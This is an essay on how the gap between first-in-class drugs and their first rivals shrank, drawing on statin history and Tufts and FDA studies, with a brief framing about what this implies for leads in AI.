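# The shrinking gap between first-in-class drugs and their rivals, and what it suggests about leads in AI

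## How drugs are developed, and what counts as a rival

A first-in-class drug is the first medicine on the market to treat a disease in a particular new way. Other companies usually follow with drugs that work the same way. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, found that in the United States the typical wait for the second drug fell from about ten years in the 1970s to a little over one year in the late 1990s. They argue that the wait was so short because most rivals were already developing their own drugs when the first one reached the market.

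The same question applies to artificial intelligence. When a company builds the first system with some new ability, the value of its lead depends partly on how long rivals take to match it. Drug approvals have exact dates going back decades, while AI has a short history and few agreed dates.

### From target to approval

A target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. Statins, a family of cholesterol-lowering drugs, all act on HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that controls how fast the body makes cholesterol. A statin blocks the spot on the enzyme where the raw material normally binds, so the liver, which makes most of the body's cholesterol, makes less. Liver cells then remove more LDL, the particle that carries harmful cholesterol, from the blood.

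Academic biochemists had mapped the outlines of the chain by 1960, and research later that decade showed that the liver adjusts its output through this one enzyme, as Akira Endo recounts in *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins* (2010). Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, guessed that some fungi would make substances that block the enzyme, since this would kill competing microbes. In April 1971 his team began testing thousands of fungal broths. The first active substance they found damaged the kidneys, but in July 1973 they isolated another, compactin, from a mold on rice from a Kyoto grain shop. Chemists more often build a drug molecule themselves than find it in nature, and synthesis is the earliest milestone that DiMasi and Paquette track.

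Animal tests come next, and they can mislead. Compactin did not lower cholesterol in rats that ate it for a week in 1974. The team spent two years finding out why. The rats' livers made eight to ten times as much of the enzyme, which cancelled the drug's effect. In 1976 the drug halved cholesterol in laying hens, and it then worked in dogs and monkeys. The British company Beecham had found compactin independently, but could not develop it as a cholesterol drug because it failed in rats.

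To test a drug in people in the United States, a company must first file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. The file describes the animal results and the planned trials. Human studies can start only after the agency and a local review board have examined it, as the FDA explains. Trials then run in three phases:

- Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks mainly at safety, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process*.
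- Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, often by comparing it with a standard treatment or another control.
- Phase III trials are larger and longer, and supply most of the safety data.

If the trials succeed, the company applies for approval to sell the drug. Companies often run their early trials abroad, so the first test in humans can come well before the American IND.

Drugs take 10 to 15 years on average to go from discovery to approval, according to an estimate cited by DiMasi and Paquette. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 138 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014, and found a median of eight years from the first human trials to approval, with a range of 4 to 20. They also tried to date the start of research on each target, using the point at which the number of publications about it began to grow exponentially.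 For the 102 drugs whose targets fitted this growth model, the median time from that point to approval was 36 years. That starting point is inferred from a statistical model, and another team that counted from selected papers on the target or the early compound got 22 years. By either measure, much of the time passes before human trials start, while findings about the target are published in journals that every company can read.

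Most candidates fail. The FDA says 25 to 30% of drugs get past phase III, probably meaning 25 to 30% of all drugs that enter human trials, not only of those that reach phase III. Toxicity and lack of effect are the obvious reasons for failure, but McNamee and colleagues note that up to a third of candidates may fail for commercial reasons. Compactin never reached the market. Sankyo dropped it in August 1980, reportedly because dogs given very high doses for two years had developed lymphoma, although the hospitals testing it in patients had reported excellent results.

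### Class, follow-on and generic

DiMasi and Paquette put drugs in the same class if they have a similar chemical structure or the same mode of action, and if doctors use them mainly for the same conditions. The first-in-class drug is the first to win approval, which may not be the first discovered or tested. A follow-on drug is any later approved drug in the class with its own active ingredient, so a new salt or formulation of an existing drug does not count. Critics of the industry prefer the term "me-too drug", which goes back at least to the 1960s and implies that the later drug adds nothing. FDA ratings only partly support that view, since about a third of follow-on drugs received a priority rating, a sign that the agency expected some gain over existing treatments.

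These classes are narrow, so a first-in-class drug can still have competitors from other classes. When the American company Merck began selling lovastatin, the first statin, doctors already had older cholesterol drugs that worked in other ways, including cholestyramine and the fibrates.

The FDA approved lovastatin on 31 August 1987 and pravastatin, the second statin, on 31 October 1991. Sankyo had discovered pravastatin while studying how dogs break down compactin, and it licensed the drug to the American company Squibb, later part of Bristol-Myers Squibb. Hara and Nagaoka (2015), in *革新的な医薬の探索開発過程の事例研究*, a Japanese case study of pravastatin, lay the two histories side by side. The main dates, with some from Endo and from American records, are these:

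| Step | Lovastatin (Merck) | Pravastatin (Sankyo) |
|---|---|---|
| Company starts looking for statins | 1978 | 1971 |
| Patent application on the molecule | June 1979 | June 1980 |
| First company trials in humans | April 1980, halted that September | March 1984 |
| Large-scale trials begin | 1984 | December 1986, in Japan |
| Application for US approval | November 1986 | January 1989 |
| US approval | August 1987 | October 1991 |

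The approval gap, meaning the time between the first and second approvals in a class, was four years and two months. About two years of that came from the FDA's slower review of pravastatin, rather than from Sankyo and its partner lagging behind Merck. The FDA approved lovastatin 290 days after the application, as the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported in 1987, when reviews of under a year were rare. Citeline's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Launching Pravachol in Mid-November at 5-10% Discount to Mevacor* dates pravastatin's application to 31 January 1989, which means its review took 33 months. The two applications were about 26 months apart.

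### Why a patent leaves room for rivals

A drug patent normally covers a molecule, sometimes with a set of close chemical relatives. It does not cover the enzyme in the patient's liver or the general idea of blocking it. A rival that finds a different molecule with the same effect can patent and sell it. The difference can be slight. Lovastatin and compactin, for example, differ by a single methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens), as the Lasker Foundation's *Akira Endo* shows in a drawing.

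Merck and Endo both found lovastatin. Endo had left Sankyo for a university at the end of 1978, and in February 1979 he isolated a substance from another mold that turned out to be the same molecule. Sankyo held the patent rights to it. According to Hara and Nagaoka, Merck could therefore sell lovastatin only in the United States and other countries that gave priority to the first inventor. For the remaining countries, Merck developed simvastatin, a chemically modified statin on which it filed its own patent.

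A generic drug, by contrast, has the same active ingredient as the original, and its maker normally has to wait for the patent on the molecule to run out. For pravastatin, that happened in April 2006, when as many as six companies could be ready to sell copies, according to the Pink Sheet's *Teva Loses Pravachol Exclusivity Period; Multiple Generics To Launch In 2006*. By then, pravastatin had been on the American market for over 14 years. It had faced another patented statin almost from the start, since the FDA approved simvastatin in December 1991.

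Generic competition tends to be intense once it begins, whereas competition from follow-on drugs can be milder. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, launched pravastatin at a wholesale price just 10% below lovastatin's. Follow-on drugs can still do a lot of damage to profits because they arrive earlier than generics. DiMasi and Paquette cite the economists Lichtenberg and Philipson, who argue that competition between patented drugs can affect a company's profits over a product's life at least as much as competition from generics.

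### When a target becomes credible

A target is promising when the only evidence for it is early, from laboratory work, animals or indirect observation, and validated once there is human evidence that acting on it treats the disease. Several events along the way can prompt a company to enter the field, and for the statins these were years apart.

Published biology and animal results attracted the first wave of companies. In July 1976 Merck signed a confidentiality agreement with Sankyo and received samples of compactin along with unpublished data. According to the Lasker Foundation, by early 1978 many companies had learned of Endo's results and were searching microbes for similar substances. Nobody had yet run a controlled trial of a statin in patients, and Endo attributes the rush to compactin's effects in dogs and monkeys.

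The first human data on compactin came in February 1978, when Akira Yamamoto, a physician in Osaka, gave it to an 18-year-old woman with a severe inherited form of high cholesterol. Her cholesterol fell from 1,000 to about 700 milligrams per deciliter, but she developed liver and muscle problems, which cleared up when treatment stopped. In eight patients with less extreme disease, cholesterol fell by roughly 30% without severe side effects. These results appeared in 1980, but a second Japanese study, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981, reached far more readers.

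By then the target had lost much of its credibility again. *Statins* (Junod, 2007), a history by the FDA's historian, describes general pessimism after a large trial of clofibrate, an older cholesterol drug, found more deaths among treated patients than among those on placebo. Merck halted its lovastatin trials in September 1980 because of rumors about Sankyo's dogs. The 1981 study helped reverse the pessimism. It prompted American physicians to seek lovastatin for patients whom other drugs had not helped, and the FDA let them use it from July 1982.

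The large trial that changed opinion tested diet and cholestyramine, which is not a statin, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. In January 1984 researchers reported that the treatment had cut heart attacks and deaths from heart disease by 19%. Merck filed its own IND for lovastatin two months later. The drug's approval in 1987 was based on lower LDL, not fewer heart attacks. By late 1991 lovastatin was selling over $1 billion a year and had about 60% of the American market for cholesterol drugs, Citeline reported. It was 1994 before a trial of simvastatin showed a large drop in deaths from heart disease.

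The date of validation therefore depends on what counts as treating the disease. A reasonable date is 1981 if lowering cholesterol is enough, but it would be 1994 if the treatment has to prevent deaths. That was three years after the second statin went on sale in the United States.

### Imitation or a race

There are two competing explanations for follow-on drugs. The first is imitation, in which a company waits until a rival's product has succeeded and then starts work on something similar, at much lower risk. The second is a race, in which several companies work on the same target before any of them has succeeded, and some drugs become follow-ons only because they were finished later. DiMasi and Paquette favor the race explanation over "after-the-fact imitation".

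Pravastatin's history fits a race between developers. Sankyo, which developed it, started before Merck, and had applied for a patent, begun human trials and started phase III trials in Japan before Merck's lovastatin was approved in August 1987. A company starting from nothing at that point would, at the usual pace, have had a drug ready between 1997 and 2002.

It is harder to tell whether the makers of atorvastatin, which later became the best-selling statin, were responding to Merck's success with lovastatin. Atorvastatin's IND took effect on 31 October 1990, three years after lovastatin's approval, and the FDA approved it in December 1996, according to the Federal Register (1997). Laboratory work must have begun before the IND, but these dates don't show how long before.

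Companies in a race may still copy from one another. Merck set out to find its own statin after studying Sankyo's samples and data. This isn't imitation in the sense used here, because Sankyo had no successful product at the time, only a promising molecule that later failed. Companies that start after a rival's good phase II or phase III result, but before the rival's drug is approved, are harder to classify. They look like racers when counted from the approval date, but the rival's success in patients may have prompted them to start.

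## What approval dates show: from ten years to about two

Most of the evidence that the wait for a second drug has shortened comes from one research group, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD) in Boston, which keeps databases of new drugs approved by the FDA. DiMasi and Paquette, who worked there, searched these databases for every drug class that opened between 1960 and 1998 and later gained a second drug. They found 72 classes, in which the FDA had approved 235 follow-on drugs by the end of 2003. Counting the first drug, the classes had an average of 4.3 drugs and a median of three, and the largest had 16.

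### From the 1970s to the late 1990s

DiMasi and Paquette grouped the classes by date of first approval and compared their approval gaps. The median gap was 10.2 years for classes that opened in the 1970s and 1.2 years for those that opened from 1995 to 1998. The mean fell from 8.2 years to 1.8.

Their paper lists all 72 gaps, and the other periods in this table come from that list:

| First drug approved | Classes | Median gap (years) | Mean gap (years) |
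|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1970s | 9, after dropping 2 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 1980–84 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 1985–89 | 14 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1990–94 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1995–98 | 18 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If the true gap had not changed, differences this large between the periods would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.0001 when comparing means, and p = 0.0005 in a test that does not assume a bell-shaped distribution).

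The 1970s figure is still shaky, because it rests on so few classes. DiMasi and Paquette excluded two as outliers: the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, which had no rival for 19.4 years, and the antibiotic rifampin, which had none for 21.6. Excluding them made the fall look smaller, since including them raises both the mean and the median to about 10.5 years. But of the nine remaining classes, four had gaps of under six years and five had gaps of over ten, so removing any one of those five lowers the median to about eight years.

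The gap was also at a high point in the 1970s. Drug classes from the 1960s had a median gap of 7.2 years, ranging from half a year for loop diuretics to almost 15 years for fibrates. The fall is therefore smaller when measured from 1960 than from 1970.

DiMasi and Paquette also fitted a straight line to the gaps:

gap = *a* + *b* × (year of first approval)

They did this four times, with and without the 1960s and with and without the late 1990s. The slope *b* was between −0.20 and −0.38, so the gap shrank by 2.0 to 3.8 years per decade. The two estimates that start in 1970 are the steeper ones. The year accounts for only 15% to 36% of the variation, so classes that opened at about the same time still differed a great deal. The straight-line trend could not have continued for much longer, because all four lines reach a gap of zero between 2000 and 2012.

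Third and fourth drugs also came sooner. The median time between the second drug in a class and the third was 16.1 years for classes from the 1960s, 4.2 for the 1970s, 3.4 for the 1980s and 1.7 for the 1990s. Over the same decades, the median time between the third drug and the fourth fell from 5.1 years to 3.7, 2.0 and 0.9. The 1990s figures probably exaggerate the speed. The 1.7-year median covers only 22 of the 33 classes from that decade, presumably because the other 11 had no third drug by the end of 2003. For earlier decades, the same calculation covers 36 of 39 classes.

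### Where one class ends and another begins

The gaps depend on what counts as a class. DiMasi and Paquette left out diagnostic products and a few classes in which one company sold every drug. They counted each generation of quinolone and cephalosporin antibiotics as a separate class. Their list therefore has norfloxacin as the first drug in its class in 1986, followed by ciprofloxacin a year later, although the first quinolone was approved in 1964.

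They also counted different companies' versions of the same hormone as rivals. Two brands of follitropin, a fertility hormone, won approval on the same day in September 1997, and two brands of glucagon, which raises blood sugar, won approval less than three months apart in 1998. One pair of asthma drugs on the list, zafirlukast and zileuton, won approval about ten weeks apart but have different targets. Zafirlukast blocks the receptor for leukotrienes, substances that tighten the airways, while zileuton blocks an enzyme the body needs to make them.

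Stricter rules would change the result slightly. Counting each antibiotic family as a single class and dropping the two hormones and the asthma pair would raise the median gap for 1995–98 from 1.2 years to 1.7. It would also lower the median for the 1970s from 10.2 years to 8.0, because the second-generation cephalosporins, with a gap of 12.7 years, would no longer count as a separate class.

### How the end date shortens recent gaps

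A more serious problem is that the data stop at the end of 2003. A class that opened in 1998 could have a gap of six years at most by then, compared with more than 30 for a class that opened in 1970. If its second drug took longer, the class was left off the list because it had no gap to measure. This bias, called truncation, means that recent classes on the list can have only short gaps, even if rivals are no faster than before.

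DiMasi and Paquette called this censoring and thought it unlikely to matter much, because even their newest classes had had five to nine years to gain a second drug. They argued that companies have little reason to launch a first follow-on much later than that, since new drugs have on average only 11 or 12 years of effective patent life before generics arrive, and a better class may have appeared in the meantime. But in seven of the 11 classes from the 1970s, the second drug came more than ten years after the first, so companies evidently thought those late drugs worth launching. The incentive to launch late may have weakened since, because a 1984 law made it easier for generics to enter the market.

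The list of dates allows two checks that DiMasi and Paquette did not report. The first is to look at the classes from each period the same number of years after that period ended. They looked at the 1995–98 classes five years after the period ended, so the equivalent cutoff for the 1970s is the end of 1984. Only five of the 11 classes from the 1970s had a second drug by then, and the median gap for those five was 5.4 years. A researcher in 1985 would have put the typical gap at about half the figure that DiMasi and Paquette reported almost 20 years later.

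The second check is to count how many classes gained a second drug within five years of the first. Every class on the list had at least five years to do so before the end date, so the end date cannot distort the count.

| First drug approved | Had a second drug five years after the period ended | Median gap among those (years) | Gained a second drug within five years of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
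| 1960s | 5 of 9 | 1.6 | 4 of 9 |
| 1970s | 5 of 11 | 5.4 | 2 of 11 |
| 1980–84 | 3 of 5 | 4.7 | 2 of 5 |
| 1985–89 | 10 of 14 | 3.5 | 10 of 14 |
| 1990–94 | 15 of 15 | 3.0 | 13 of 15 |
| 1995–98 | 18 of 18 | 1.2 | 16 of 18 |

With equal cut-offs, the median falls by about four years instead of nine between the 1970s and the late 1990s. The 1960s look almost as fast as the late 1990s, but only because the cut-off excludes the four slowest 1960s classes. The five-year count is the better guide, and it rises from 2 of 11 classes in the 1970s to 16 of 18 in the late 1990s.

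The list still leaves out drugs from 1995–98 that had no follow-on by the end of 2003 but might gain one later. DiMasi and Paquette searched commercial databases of drugs in development and found five drugs, three of them for rare diseases, with similar compounds still in clinical trials. All five had already gone five years without a follow-on. Adding them as slow cases lowers the late-1990s figure to 16 of 23, or 70%, compared with 18% for the 1970s. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

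So the gap shrank even after allowing for truncation, although by how much is uncertain. At least in classes that gained a second drug, that drug usually took more than five years to arrive in the 1970s, but five years or less by the late 1990s.

### First-in-class drugs that never face a rival

*An Analysis of Follow-On Development in New Drug Classes, January 1986-June 2018*, by three FDA researchers (Lanthier, Kerr and Miller, 2019), found that nearly two-thirds of first-in-class drugs had no follow-on, though some of the newer ones may still get one. Drugs for rare disorders were less likely to have a follow-on than drugs for common conditions.

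The Tufts medians therefore measure how quickly a second drug arrives only in classes that get one. A company with a first-in-class drug can expect to have the class to itself for longer, often for as long as the patent lasts. The classes on the 2004 list were probably more attractive to rivals than most. Of the 48 that opened after a 1983 law created incentives for rare-disease drugs, only seven began with such a drug. The FDA had given a priority rating to 80% of the first-in-class drugs on the whole list.

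It seems unlikely that the missing classes produced the fall. If two-thirds of the first-in-class drugs of 1995–98 never gained a rival, the 18 classes on the list came from a total of about 54. The 16 that gained a second drug within five years would then be 30% of the total, still well above the 18% for the 1970s, and counting the missing classes of the 1970s would lower that decade's share too. Bringing the late 1990s down to 18% would take 70 extra classes without a second drug in five years, even with none added to the 1970s.

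### What happened after 1998

The later Tufts figures do not continue the fall. For classes that opened from 2000 to 2003, Tufts CSDD (2009) put the gap at 2.5 years, about twice the figure for the late 1990s. A later study covered 40 classes that opened between 1998 and 2011. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reported its median gap as 4.7 years for 1998–2004 and 2.3 years for 2005–11. A quarter of the second drugs came within six months of the first. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016), a published version of the study, found a median of 2.7 years across 43 classes.

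| Classes opened | Year of the Tufts report | Second drugs counted up to | Median gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–98 | 2004 | 2003 | 1.2 |
| 2000–03 | 2009 | 2009 at the latest | 2.5 |
| 1998–2004 | 2015 | apparently 2014 | 4.7 |
| 2005–11 | 2015 | apparently 2014 | 2.3 |
| 1998–2011 | 2015 | apparently 2014 | 2.7 |

In the second and third rows, the median for 1998 to 2004 is almost twice the median for 2000 to 2003, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. Part of the reason must be the cutoff dates for counting second drugs. In 2009, a class that had opened in 2003 could show a gap of about six years at most. The 2015 study counted products on the market by 2014, which gave slow second drugs another five years to appear, according to Mezher (2015) in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, a report for a society of regulatory professionals.

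Different lists of classes probably explain some of the rest. The longer period includes three more years of new classes, and with so few classes, a few additions can shift the median a lot. Applied Clinical Trials' *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (2015) describes the 40 classes as "pharmacologic", and the researchers may have defined them differently from those in the 2004 paper. Working out how much each factor contributed would require comparing the lists class by class.

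The drop from 4.7 years to 2.3 deserves even more suspicion. Tufts presented this 51% cut in the period of exclusivity as a sign that competition had intensified. But classes from 1998–2004 had at least ten years to gain a second drug, whereas a class that opened in 2011 had only about three, so it could make the list only if its second drug came quickly.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose nothing changed after 2004, so that half of all second drugs still took longer than 4.7 years. Suppose also that new classes opened at an even rate from 2005 to 2011 and the data ended in December 2014. The median researchers would see depends on how the gaps are distributed. If they are spread evenly between zero and 9.4 years, it is about 3.2 years. If a class without a second drug has the same chance of gaining one every year, which produces a long tail of slow cases, it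 is about 2.4 years, almost exactly what Tufts reported. Second drugs may really have become faster after 2004, but these two medians aren't enough to show it.

The rise from the late 1990s to the early 2000s is more believable, because truncation can't easily explain it. With a median of 4.7 years, just over half of the 1998–2004 classes on the Tufts list had a second drug within five years. For 1995–98 the share was 89%, or 70% with the five pending cases included. The FDA researchers, Lanthier and colleagues, also found that follow-on drugs were more common in the 1990s than in the 2000s, and that they came faster. Truncation would tend to make the more recent decade look faster, not slower. They suggest that companies had turned towards rare diseases, and that insurers had become less willing to pay for drugs with no clear advantage over existing ones.

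The late 1990s therefore look like an unusually fast period, even compared with the years that followed. A range of two to five years fits the later classes better than a single number. The low end comes from studies with little follow-up time, which could miss slow cases, and the high end comes from the one group of classes that researchers could follow for a decade or more.

### Classes that opened after 2011

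None of these Tufts figures covers a class that opened after 2011, and more recent numbers measure other things. The consultancy L.E.K. looked at drugs approved by the FDA from 2012 to 2023 that were not the first in their class. It counted 28 fast followers, apparently those within two years of the first drug, and 161 late followers, so only 15% were fast. But this is a count of individual drugs, some of which may be the fifth or tenth in a class that opened decades earlier, and it includes only drugs with available sales figures.

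An analysis by the health data company IQVIA, described in pharmaphorum's *Is the launch environment really more competitive now?* (2022), suggests that new drugs now enter leading classes faster. IQVIA took five of the best-selling classes from each of three periods and counted the new drugs that entered them over as many as 16 years. In classes that led the market between 1997 and 2005, including the statins, a new drug arrived about once every three years. In classes that led from 2015 to 2021, including hepatitis C antivirals and a group of cancer drugs called PD-1 and PD-L1 antibodies, almost one arrived each year.

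Best-selling classes are a poor sample, since large sales attract rivals. Some classes in the last group also began in the 1990s, so the comparison isn't limited to recent ones. Still, it suggests that very lucrative classes gain rivals faster than they used to. That could be true even if the average gap had stopped falling, because the FDA's finding covers all new classes, including the many that attract no rivals.

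### Slow approvals in the United States

The gap between approvals depends on the FDA's speed as well as the companies'. It grows when the FDA takes longer to review the second drug in a class than the first, as happened with pravastatin. This was probably common, because most first-in-class drugs had a priority rating and most follow-on drugs did not, so slow ordinary reviews would have delayed the followers more. Companies could also sell a drug in Europe for years before applying in the United States.

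Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, show how much the gap could differ between markets. On the American list, propranolol is first, in November 1967, and metoprolol is second, in August 1978, 10.7 years later. Kettler (1998), in *Competition Through Innovation, Innovation Through Competition*, reproduces prescription shares for five beta-blockers from another market, which she does not name. The first drug arrived there in 1965 and two more followed in 1970, a gap of about five years. A fourth arrived in 1976 and a fifth in 1977, so doctors in that market had five beta-blockers before Americans had a second.

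That example comes from the 1960s, so it does not affect the 10.2-year median for the 1970s, but it suggests that some of the long early gaps reflect slow entry into the American market more than a lack of rival drugs. FDA reviews became faster in the 1990s, after a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Faster reviews would have shortened the gaps even if the companies themselves had been no quicker.

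A series from another country could help to separate the two effects, but the only one available is small. DiMasi and Paquette summarize a 1999 study by Towse and Leighton of 19 classes that opened in the United Kingdom between 1961 and 1997. The mean gap was 6.5 years in the 1960s, 2.5 in the 1970s and 2.0 in the 1990s. The gap shrank in both countries, which counts against the idea that the FDA alone caused the American fall. But British gaps were already short in the 1970s, when American ones were at their longest. This is what one would expect if much of the American delay was specific to the United States, although only two British classes date from that decade, so the difference could easily be chance.

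Kettler also prints a widely noticed chart by the investment bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, showing how many years ten famous drugs each had before their first rival. The gaps shrink steadily, from ten years for propranolol to six for the ulcer drug cimetidine, four for lovastatin and a few months for the HIV drug saquinavir. All ten pairs of drugs also appear on the Tufts list, so the chart adds no independent evidence. The gaps on the full list shrink much less steadily. For example, propranolol is the chart's only drug from the 1960s, but the loop diuretics of that decade had a rival within about six months.

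DiMasi and Paquette cite some supporting evidence from other industries. In a study of 46 innovations, the economists Agarwal and Gort found that the mean time before a first competitor entered fell from about 33 years around 1900 to a little under 3.5 years in 1967–86. The trend may have reached drugs only after it was well under way in other industries.

### Who paid for the studies

The drug industry helps fund the Tufts center. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011), a later paper in the same line of work, discloses unrestricted grants to the center from drug companies, contract research firms and trade associations. PhRMA, the American industry's main trade group, paid for part of that project. DiMasi had consulted for drug companies and served as an expert witness in lawsuits involving them. He and Faden state that they conducted the research independently.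 Kettler's employer, the Office of Health Economics in London, received an annual grant from the British industry's trade association, and the German drug company Bayer supported her paper.

The drug industry had a stake in how long these gaps were. Critics accused companies of wasting money on copies of successful drugs, and some wanted regulators to reject any new drug that was no better than an existing one. Short gaps help answer those critics because they suggest that companies were already developing their rival drugs before the first one succeeded.

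The risk of bias in the 2004 paper is limited because the approval dates are public and the paper lists every pair of drugs, so anyone can redraw the classes and recalculate the gaps. The later medians reached the public mainly through press releases and short news reports, which highlighted the 51% drop but did not explain that the newer classes had had less time to gain a slow rival. Lanthier and colleagues, who worked for the regulator, also found that follow-on drugs came quickly in the 1990s, but they found a slowdown afterwards that the Tufts releases did not emphasize.

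## What development histories show: rivals already at work

A second drug can arrive soon after the first because its maker copied the first quickly or was already close to finishing its own. Approval dates alone can't show which happened, so DiMasi and Paquette also collected development histories. For each follow-on drug, they looked for the dates when its maker first synthesized it, first gave it to a person, filed an investigational new drug application (IND), and began phase II and phase III trials. They checked which of these steps the maker had taken by the time the FDA approved the first drug in the class.

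When the FDA approved the statin lovastatin in August 1987, its rival pravastatin was already in phase III trials in Japan, so it counts as having reached phase III by then. Atorvastatin does not count as having an IND, because its IND took effect three years later.

Without such dates, it is easy to get the order of events wrong. Lovastatin was the only statin on the American market when atorvastatin's IND took effect in October 1990, and the American company Warner-Lambert must have invented atorvastatin before that. Yet Gupta (2014) writes in *Restructuring Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation* that four statins were already on the market when Warner-Lambert invented the drug. Atorvastatin looked like a later idea than it was because the market was much more crowded by the time the FDA approved it in 1996.

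### Where rivals stood when the first drug won approval

The table gives the share of follow-on drugs that had passed each step before the first approval in their class:

| First drug approved | Synthesized | Tested in humans | IND filed | Phase II begun | Phase III begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32% | 17% | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| 1970s | 45% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 85% | 50% | 30% | 31% | 11% |
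| 1985–89 | 100% | 67% | 55% | 48% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 100% | 92% | 59% | 75% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 100% | 96% | 85% | 83% | 67% |

In drug classes from the 1960s, companies had tested only 17% of the follow-on drugs in people before the first drug in the class was approved. In classes from 1995–98, they had tested 96% by that point, and two-thirds of the follow-on drugs were already in phase III trials. DiMasi and Paquette concluded that companies usually race each other to develop a new class, and that the drug later called the breakthrough is the one that finished first.

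Many of the histories have missing dates. For the 1995–98 classes, the researchers had an IND date for 34 follow-on drugs, a date of first human testing for 23 and a date of synthesis for only 12. Each column therefore describes a somewhat different set of drugs, which is why the 1970s row can show more drugs in phase III than in phase II. The missing dates probably don't matter much for the main result. The 96% is 22 drugs out of 23, and in the larger group with IND dates, companies had filed INDs for 29 of the 34 drugs before the first approval.

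The old classes also contain more drugs. The nine classes from the 1960s had at least 44 follow-on drugs between them, while the 18 from 1995–98 had only about two each. The fifth or tenth drug in an old class might reach the market decades after the first, and each such drug lowers the share.

Counting classes instead of drugs removes this problem. At least one follow-on drug was in human trials at the time of the first approval in 4 of 9 classes from the 1960s, 4 of 11 from the 1970s, and all 11 of the 1995–98 classes with known dates. For phase III trials, the counts are 1 of 9, 2 of 11 and 9 of 10. The rise is smaller than in the table but still large.

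### Why the recent shares had to be high

The end date that shortens recent approval gaps also inflates these shares. A follow-on drug entered the data only if the FDA approved it by the end of 2003. In a class from 1995–98, that left five to nine years after the first approval. A company that started from nothing at the first approval would have needed 10 to 15 years, by an estimate that DiMasi and Paquette cite, so its drug could not have been in the data. The cutoff therefore made the 100% figure for synthesis close to certain.

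The figure for human testing is almost as constrained. Given the eight-year median that McNamee and colleagues found, a company that began human trials the day after the first approval would have had a roughly even chance of making the cutoff if the class opened in early 1995, and a poor chance if it opened in late 1998. Follow-on drugs in the 1960s classes had between 34 and 44 years to make it.

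Applying an equally early cutoff, the end of 1984, to the 1970s classes shows the effect. Only five of the 11 classes had a second drug by then. Four of the 11 had a rival in human trials when the first drug won approval, and those four were probably among the five, because rivals that are further along tend to arrive sooner. If so, a researcher in 1985 would have found early rivals in four of five classes, or 80%, which is similar to the late 1990s result. The full data give four of 11, or 36%.

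DiMasi and Paquette thought this problem mattered even less here than for the approval gap, because these classes already had several competitors and companies had little incentive to add more. DiMasi later made the point more strongly in Pharmalot's *Many 'me-too' drugs didn't start off that way* (2015), saying that once a class has approved drugs, it is almost too late for a company to start. A drug begun that late would soon face cheap generics.

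If he is right, few late starters are missing, because few exist. But in the 1960s classes, companies began testing 83% of the follow-on drugs in people only after the first drug was approved, and those drugs still reached the market. The economics may have changed after the 1984 law on generics, so the old classes don't settle whether he is right. The center's later data are more useful.

### The 2015 count

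Tufts repeated the exercise for classes that opened between 1998 and 2011, using follow-on drugs approved by 2014. Its announcement, reprinted as Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015), led with a figure of 90%. This was the share of follow-on drugs in classes from 2005–11 that had entered human trials, or at least had an IND, before the first approval. Mezher also gives the figures for the whole period, which are much lower:

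| Step taken before the first approval | Classes from 1995–98 (2004 study) | Classes from 1998–2011 | Classes from 2005–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trials | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Phase II | 83% | 60% | 83% |
| Phase III | 67% | 42% | 57% |

Since the whole period includes 2005–11, the share in human trials for the 1998–2004 classes must be below 66%. The study covered 108 drugs in 40 classes, according to Applied Clinical Trials, so 68 were follow-on drugs. If between a third and a half of those belonged to the 2005–11 classes, the share for the 1998–2004 classes was roughly 42% to 54%.

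The share falls from 96% for the 1995–98 classes to around half for the 1998–2004 classes, then rises to 90% for the 2005–11 classes. Drug companies are unlikely to have changed their habits this sharply twice in 15 years. A simpler explanation is that the researchers could wait longer for slow rivals in some classes than in others: five to nine years for the first group, ten to 17 for the second, and three to ten for the third. The share is low only in the second group, where late starters had time to finish. Differences in how the two studies defined a class may also have contributed.

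The 66% figure also counts against DiMasi's remark that starting after an approval is almost too late. It implies that about a third of the follow-on drugs, or roughly 23, entered human trials only after the first drug in their class was approved. The FDA had approved all of them by 2014, and it may have approved more such late entrants since. Some of these companies may have started laboratory work well before the first approval, so they were not necessarily imitators. But a large minority of rivals were much further behind than the headline suggested.

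All these shares leave out rivals that failed, as well as first-in-class drugs without a follow-on, which are the majority in the count by Lanthier and colleagues. In some of those classes, several companies may have competed and only one succeeded, while in others nobody else may have tried.

### Which drug started first

Patent filings are usually earlier evidence of a drug's origin than trials are. Sankyo applied for its patent on pravastatin almost four years before it first tested the drug in people. According to the 2015 announcement in Applied Clinical Trials, every follow-on drug had a patent filed somewhere in the world before the first approval in its class, and 96% had one filed in the United States. These figures apparently cover only the 2005–11 classes. For the full set of 79 follow-on drugs in 43 classes, DiMasi and Chakravarthy say only that a "substantial majority" had a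 patent filed and were in clinical development. Truncation makes high shares almost inevitable here too, since companies normally file for patents long before approval.

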